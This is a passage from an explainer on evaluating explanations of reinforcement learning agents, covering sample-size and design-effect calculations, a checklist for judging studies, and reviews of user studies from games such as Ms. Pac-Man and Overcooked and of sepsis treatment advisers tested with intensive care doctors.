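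2. Find the standard error, the typical amount by which chance shifts the difference between the groups. With n answers per group, it is √(0.4775 / n).
3. Set the threshold. If the explanation has no effect, the difference will be more than 1.96 standard errors from zero only 5% of the time.
4. Add a margin for power. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the real difference must be another 0.84 standard errors away from zero, which makes 2.80 in total.
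5. Solve for n. The rise of 0.15 has to equal 2.80 standard errors, so

n = 0.4775 × (2.80 / 0.15)² ≈ 166.4

Rounding up gives 167 answers per group. Smaller effects require many more answers. Detecting a rise half as large, 7.5 points, would take about 690 per group.

Most studies ask each person several questions, and those answers aren't independent. Someone who has understood the forecast will tend to get most of them right, and someone who has misread it will tend to get most of them wrong. A tenth answer from the same person therefore adds less information than an answer from somebody new. If each person gives m answers and any two answers from the same person have a correlation of ρ (rho), researchers multiply the number of answers by the design effect:

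design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each person gives ten answers and the correlation between answers from the same person is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. Each group then needs 167 × 1.9 ≈ 317 answers, or 32 people.

A researcher who treated the answers as independent would divide 167 by 10 and recruit only 17 people per group. With a correct analysis, the study would have about a 54% chance of detecting the rise instead of 80%. If the researcher also ignored the correlation in the analysis, an explanation with no effect would appear to have one more than 15% of the time, three times the intended rate.

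Asking more questions helps only up to a point. The table shows how many people each group needs.

| Answers per person | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 167 | 167 | 167 |
| 4 | 42 | 55 | 80 |
| 10 | 17 | 32 | 62 |
| 50 | 4 | 20 | 53 |

The correlation is hard to guess, so researchers should estimate it from a pilot study or plan for a high value. They also need to recruit extra people to allow for exclusions. Amitai and colleagues' first study of COViz and the study of RACCER each excluded slightly more than a fifth of their participants. If a fifth of participants fail the checks, researchers need to recruit 40 to end up with a group of 32. These figures are for separate groups, and a within-participants study needs a different calculation.

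The same problem affects published results. Towers and colleagues' tests of answer times pooled 400 answers per explanation, four from each of 100 people. If the correlation between answers from the same person were 0.1, those 400 answers would estimate average accuracy about as precisely as 308 independent ones.

### A checklist for published studies

| Question | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| Did anyone test whether the explanation was true of the agent? | People may have learned a convincing falsehood |
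| Does the main result measure what people did? | It is an average of satisfaction or trust ratings |
| Does the task match the decision the explanation is meant to improve? | A tool for supervisors was tested only on predicting the next action |
| Could someone succeed without understanding the later rewards? | The obvious action is nearly always right, or the explanation contains the answer |
| Is there a group without explanations, and a fair rival? | The only comparison is with guessing or with a badly made alternative |
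| Were the test states new, and were some of the agents faulty? | Trusting every choice would earn a high score |
| Do the participants resemble the intended users? | The paper doesn't say who they were or how many took part |
| How many people did the checks remove from each group? | One group lost far more people than the others |
| Were people confident when they were right and doubtful when they were wrong? | The paper reports only average confidence |
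| Did the researchers choose the main comparison and the sample size in advance? | One significant result stands out among many tests |
| Does the analysis allow for several answers from the same person? | The sample size in the tests is the number of answers |
| How large is the improvement, and how uncertain? | The paper reports a p-value but no confidence interval |

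## What user studies have found

Researchers who test explanations on volunteers mostly use games. They train the agents themselves, so they know each agent's goal and can mark people's answers right or wrong. Studies with doctors involve more realistic decisions, but often nobody knows the best treatment for a given patient, which makes it harder to tell whether an explanation has helped.

### Saliency maps and reward bars

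*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* reports a study by Oregon State University researchers of 124 people who had never taken a course in AI. Each participant watched an agent play a simple strategy game with saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. The agent had to attack one of four targets on each turn. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies were damaged. It kept its remaining health when it moved to a new map, so an attack could still affect its score several turns later.

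On each of 14 turns, participants predicted what the agent would attack, then saw its actual choice along with any explanation, so an explanation could help only with later predictions. At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions for accuracy.

People who saw both the maps and the bars described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). The researchers conclude that both were needed for a significant improvement over no explanation, but this result doesn't show that adding maps to the bars helped. When they pooled the two groups that saw bars and compared them with the two that didn't, the difference was also significant (p = 0.012), while the same comparison for maps was not significant (p = 0.086). The bars may therefore account for much of the improvement.

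The bars also seem to have made people think about later rewards. Nine of the 13 participants who mentioned that the agent looked ahead had seen bars, as had all eight who noticed a fault in its forecasts. The agent predicted large penalties for attacking allies, although it seemed to attack them only when it had no other choice. It had learned its Q-values while sometimes choosing random actions, so they still included penalties for random attacks that it no longer made. Most people who saw the bars missed this mismatch between the agent's forecasts and its behaviour.

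Explanations helped people less in predicting the agent's actions. On three turns, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate. On one of these turns, it was enough to guess that the agent would attack the weakest enemy, but some people with both explanations tried to use everything they had seen. The group with both explanations also hit the time limit 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. On two other turns, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, and every group did worse than random guessing. No group's predictions improved over the session.

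### Recognising an agent's goal

Towers and colleagues asked 100 people recruited online to identify the goals of four Ms. Pac-Man agents. One agent earned rewards for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, and a third for staying alive. The fourth lost reward for every moment it stayed alive, so its goal was to die quickly. For each question, participants saw an explanation of one agent's decision on a particular screen and picked one of the four goals. They answered four questions for each type of explanation.

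| Explanation | What participants saw | Correct answers | People with at least three of four right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset Similarity Explanation | A video of a similar moment in the agent's training | 53.0% | 44 |
| Temporal Reward Decomposition | A description and plot of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 9 |
| Next action | A sentence naming the agent's next action | 28.7% | 8 |
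| SARFA | A saliency map | 22.5% | 5 |

Random guessing would give 25% correct answers, and about five in 100 people who guessed would get at least three right. The two explanations that look ahead had the best results, which seems to support showing people the future, although the result for expected rewards depends largely on one goal. When the agent was trying to die, participants recognised its goal 50.5% of the time, because it was the only agent that expected negative rewards. They averaged about 30% for the other three goals.

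One goal also raised the score for the next-action sentences. Participants recognised the agent that was trying to stay alive 46.5% of the time, compared with an average of about 23% for the other three goals. However, they chose survival as the answer to 144 of the 400 questions, and it was correct for only 100. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe an agent was trying to survive or eat dots.

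When participants saw saliency maps, their most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For example, they most often thought that the agent whose goal was to die was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen that matter to the network for a given goal differ from those people consider important. A network can be sensitive to a dot even if the agent's goal isn't to eat it, but someone looking at a highlighted dot may not realise this.

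The videos were clearly the most useful, although accuracy with them ranged from 40.5% for the agent that ate dots to 69.3% for the one that ate energy pills and ghosts. The study had no group without explanations, so the only comparisons are with guessing and the other methods. The videos also showed an agent pursuing its goal, and people may have just recognised what it was doing. If so, a clip from a random moment might have worked just as well. Comparing the two kinds of clip would show whether choosing a similar situation helps.

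Participants' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy only with the videos. For the videos, accuracy rose from 31.2% for unconfident answers to 60.3% for very confident ones, excluding the five answers that people were very unconfident about. With the next-action sentences, people were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers, but only about 28% of those were right. They rated how well the explanation helped them understand the goal at 3.56 out of 5 for the videos and 3.50 for the sentences, so someone who relied on these ratings would think the two were about equally good.

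### Explanations during play

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested explanations that people had to use while busy working with an agent. They played Overcooked-AI, a game in which a person and an agent make soup together. One part of the agent chose a subtask, such as putting an onion in a pot, and another carried it out. The explanations announced the current subtask in text at the bottom of the screen or in a synthetic voice. Each of the 38 participants played four 80-second sessions with text, speech or no explanations.

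The groups with explanations scored 114 on average, compared with 125 for the group without them, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.136). Scores rose by 9.3 points per session with explanations and 4.6 without, a difference that was also not significant (p = 0.087). Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to an agent, but people who start with lower scores also have more room to improve. The study could detect only large effects, so it doesn't show that the explanations were useless.

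People felt less of a bond with the agent when it spoke. They rated the bond at 3.23 out of 7, compared with 4.26 when it used text and 4.65 when it gave no explanations. The difference remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of ratings they tested.

Fernandes and Sardinha think people heard the announcements as promises, although the agent reconsidered its subtask at every step. Even a participant who saw the announcements as text complained that the agent kept announcing one thing and doing another. The announcements were faithful because they came directly from the part of the agent that chose its subtasks, but each was true only when the agent made it. An explanation of a late reward can have the same problem. "I'm going to open the door" is of little use to a partner if the agent may switch subtasks at the hot tile.

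Several people in the text group also said they hadn't noticed the text until later sessions. Experience may have mattered too, since participants rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10. Fernandes and Sardinha cite an earlier Minecraft study by Paleja and colleagues in which explanations of what the agent was currently doing helped novices, while experts did worse when they received explanations. The agent in that study followed rules the researchers had written by hand.

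Heinrich, Keshavarzi and Arslan (2026), in *Explain Decisions, Not Just Predictions!*, compared descriptive, generative and causal explanations of reinforcement learning agents. They found that the explanations' perceived usefulness differed depending on whether people were trying to predict an agent or understand it. They also tested the explanations without users and found problems with the faithfulness of the causal ones.

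### A sepsis adviser that learns from survival

Most of the evidence from professionals concerns sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise it. Too much or too little of either can be dangerous, and specialists disagree about the best doses.

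The AI Clinician is a reinforcement learning system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. It learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care patients in Boston (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*). It divides each record into four-hour blocks, assigns the patient in each block to one of 750 states, and recommends doses for that state.

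*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) explains that the original sepsis treatment system received a positive reward if the patient was alive 90 days after entering intensive care and a negative one if the patient had died. Many later treatment decisions can therefore come between a dose and the reward. Researchers also can't go back and give the same patient a different dose. The paper also notes that sepsis has no high-performance simulator, so counterfactual methods that force a different action and observe what follows would be hard to use.

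They also trained a version with an earlier signal, a 30-point penalty for decisions that matched any of four hazardous scenarios, such as giving a patient with low blood pressure no vasopressors and little or no fluid. Across 984,269 data points, the original version chose such actions 20,079 times, the new version 18,929 times and doctors 21,489 times. An explanation of the new version's advice would need to distinguish the influence of the penalty from that of the dose's predicted effect on survival. Separate reward bars could show the difference.

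Hospitals do not use reinforcement learning agents to choose sepsis treatments. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to concerns about bias and a poor fit with how experts make decisions. Researchers have therefore had to test explanations on written cases and in simulations.

### Whether an explanation changes the dose

Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluids and vasopressors for patients described on a computer. After four practice cases, each doctor prescribed for 12 patients. For some patients, the doctors saw only the medical data. For others, they also saw the doses that other doctors had given similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommended doses, or its recommendations with an explanation. The table shows how far the average doses with each kind of added information differed from those prescribed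 using only the medical data.

| Additional information | Difference in fluids (ml per hour) | Difference in vasopressors (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's recommendations changed doctors' doses significantly with or without an explanation, and adding the explanation had no measurable effect. Seeing other doctors' doses had no significant effect. The figures are averages of absolute differences, so they would be above zero even if the extra information had no effect, because doctors vary in what they prescribe.

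The explanation was also very limited. It listed the five measurements closest to the average for the patient's assigned state. This helped show why the system had put the patient in that state, but not why it recommended a particular dose or how the dose might affect survival. From an equivalent explanation at the fork, the supervisor would learn that the agent recognised a room with a key, but nothing about the door. The experiment is therefore good evidence against this kind of explanation, but it didn't test one that describes later rewards.

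Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely. On average, trainees rated the usefulness of the explanations at 2.22 out of 5 and senior doctors at 1.97. Some doctors thought the listed measurements made little physiological sense. Nagendran and colleagues also suggest that the recommendation alone may have had as much influence as it could.

Nor would a larger effect necessarily have been good news, because the experiment measured influence and not the quality of the doctors' decisions.

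An average can also hide different responses, since the average dose may hardly change if an explanation makes some doctors rely on advice and others ignore it. The AI Clinician Explorer is an interface that compares the system's recommendations with the treatment that past patients received (Medical Xpress, 2023). In a study of 24 clinicians who used it on four cases, the researchers called the main responses "ignore", "rely", "consider" and "negotiate", according to HealthITAnalytics' *AI May Improve Clinician Decision-Making Within ICUs*.

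### Unsafe advice in a simulated ward

An explanation could be more valuable when the advice is dangerous. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 38 doctors each treated six patients in a mock ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors saw advice that appeared to come from an AI system, but the researchers had written it. The advice was safe for four patients and recommended extreme doses for the other two.

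The doctors chose doses before and after seeing the advice, then said whether they would stop it if a machine were about to carry it out. They stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract reports 92% for unsafe advice, but this includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion and did not stop the advice themselves. For 38 of the unsafe recommendations, the nurse then tried to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors who had stopped the advice agreed to let it go ahead.

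Four explanations appeared beside every recommendation:

- how much higher the recommended action's Q-value was than those of the alternatives
- the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death
- the five most important measurements
- the three most influential examples from training

The first two are fairly close to what the supervisor at the fork needs, because they concern the consequences of an action. But every doctor saw all four explanations every time, so the 83% doesn't show whether any of them helped. Experienced doctors may have recognised an extreme dose without reading further.

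In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) looked for indirect evidence in the same experiment. They had usable eye-tracking data for 19 of the 38 doctors. These doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. For each explanation, the averages were 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that was not significant.

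The researchers conclude that the explanations did not appear to protect the doctors from unsafe advice. The evidence is weak, since the study had too few participants to detect a difference reliably. Eye movements also can't show whether someone used an explanation, because a doctor might see at a glance that the advice was wrong, or stare at a chart without understanding it.

Doctors' ratings of an explanation's usefulness were unrelated to how much they looked at it. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the training examples 1.4, compared with 3.2 for the explanations overall. But in the Ms. Pac-Man study, videos from training led to the most correct answers. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a video of an agent chasing ghosts makes its goal easy to see, while a few past patients' cases may not show why a dose is right for the next patient.

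### Advice that is often wrong

Even poor advice may sometimes improve people's decisions. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system on the records of 6,928 sepsis patients. Its recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall, but it performed significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 US critical care physicians six complex decisions and one of three types of advice. The paper's abstract doesn't mention reinforcement learning, so the results may concern a different kind of system.

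Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions, although always following the recommendations would have led them to it in only 31.8%. Physicians who received less prescriptive advice chose the optimal treatment significantly less often, in 42.9% of decisions. This is surprising if people decide better when advice leaves more of the reasoning to them. The researchers think the simple recommendations probably prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessments.

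The figures show that the quality of a decision can differ greatly from the quality of the advice. A study that counted only how often people followed the system would not detect this difference. The figures don't show that poor recommendations are better than none, because all three groups received advice, and physicians without any might also have chosen the optimal treatment more than half the time.

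Sivaraman and colleagues asked 25 physicians to think aloud as they treated complex sepsis cases, in order to study their reasoning. The physicians saw different combinations of eight types of information, including recommendations, unusual features of the case and what other doctors had done. They disliked input on decisions that seemed straightforward, such as whether to treat low blood pressure at all. Learning that other doctors agreed on a treatment led many to question their first choice.

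One prototype showed a patient's predicted risk of needing a second drug and updated it when the physician selected another plan. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* reports that such differences in risk helped physicians weigh their options once they were open to alternatives. The supervisor needs a similar comparison between the coin and the door. The paper presents its finding as something to test in a quantitative study, because it examined how the information affected physicians' thinking, not whether it improved their decisions.

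### How the studies compare

| Study | Task | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* | Describe how the agent decides | 124 people without AI training | No explanation | Better descriptions with maps and bars together |
| Towers and colleagues | Identify the agent's goal | 100 people recruited online | Guessing and other explanations | Only the videos beat guessing for every goal |
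| Fernandes and Sardinha | Make soup with the agent | 38 people, mostly experienced gamers | No explanation | No significant difference in scores |
| Nagendran and colleagues (2023) | Prescribe for written cases | 86 intensive care doctors | The same advice without an explanation | No additional effect on doses |
| Festor and colleagues (2025) | Accept or stop advice | 38 intensive care doctors | Safe advice | 83% of unsafe advice stopped, but no test of the explanations |
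| Sivaraman and colleagues (228 physicians) | Choose a treatment | 228 critical care physicians | Other types of advice | 56.3% optimal with simple recommendations, 42.9% with less prescriptive advice |

Only three of these studies compared people who saw an explanation with people who did the same task without one, and only one found that explanations helped. In that study, participants had at least eight minutes for each turn. The doctors in the 2023 experiment spent about 80 seconds on each case, and the Overcooked players had to read or listen while they cooked. Having more time may make explanations more useful, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

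People also tend to do best when the explanation almost shows the answer, as when they used reward bars to say which rewards an agent prioritised. It is much harder to show that people can use an explanation to answer questions that go beyond what it displays, as they had to when making predictions in the strategy game.

The studies with doctors provide little evidence about late rewards. Neither the 2023 experiment nor the 2025 simulation can show whether doctors would make better decisions if they knew which later outcomes the system predicted.

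### Whether presentation or training is to blame

The explanations may have been sound but badly presented, or participants may have had too little time to learn them. Some evidence supports this. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, half the participants finished the survey, which had 16 goal questions and four types of explanation, in about 14 minutes or less. Several said that the task or the explanations confused them. Some Overcooked players overlooked the text, so they could hardly have benefited from it. Nagendran and colleagues describe their list of measurements as a basic form of explanation.

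The argument is most convincing for the plots of expected rewards, because they contained the information participants needed. The agent that tried to stay alive earned 0.5 at every step, while the one that tried to die lost 0.5. The other two earned 1 each time they ate something, and dots are far more common than energy pills and ghosts. Someone who knew these rules and could read the plot should have been able to tell most of the goals apart. Participants usually couldn't, so a clearer plot or more training might help a great deal.

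The same argument doesn't work for a sentence saying that the agent will move left, because any of the four agents might do that. No amount of training would let people work out the goal from the sentence alone. The sentences were also easy to read, and participants rated them almost as highly as the videos, so the sentences probably scored low because they lacked information, not because they were poorly presented.

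Extra time and detail don't always help either. Participants in the strategy game had a 20-minute tutorial, but those with the most information still made the worst predictions on three turns. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, people who took longer to answer were only somewhat more accurate, with a correlation of 0.325.

Better presentation could do harm if it only makes advice more persuasive. Nagendran and colleagues describe an earlier non-medical experiment in which people moved further towards an AI system's answer when it came with an explanation, whether the explanation was good or poor. They also cite a study of a tool for choosing psychiatric medication, in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately bad recommendations.

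Researchers could test the argument by checking first whether people can read an explanation and then whether they can use it. At the fork, they could ask the supervisor on which move the agent expects the +10, and then whether to let it go LEFT when only three moves remain. If most people get the first question wrong, the chart needs a better design or people need more training. If they get it right but still send the agent LEFT, they can read the chart but don't know how to apply it. Towers and colleagues don't report whether people who answered their comprehension questions correctly were better at identifying goals. None of the three studies with volunteers compared different amounts of training.
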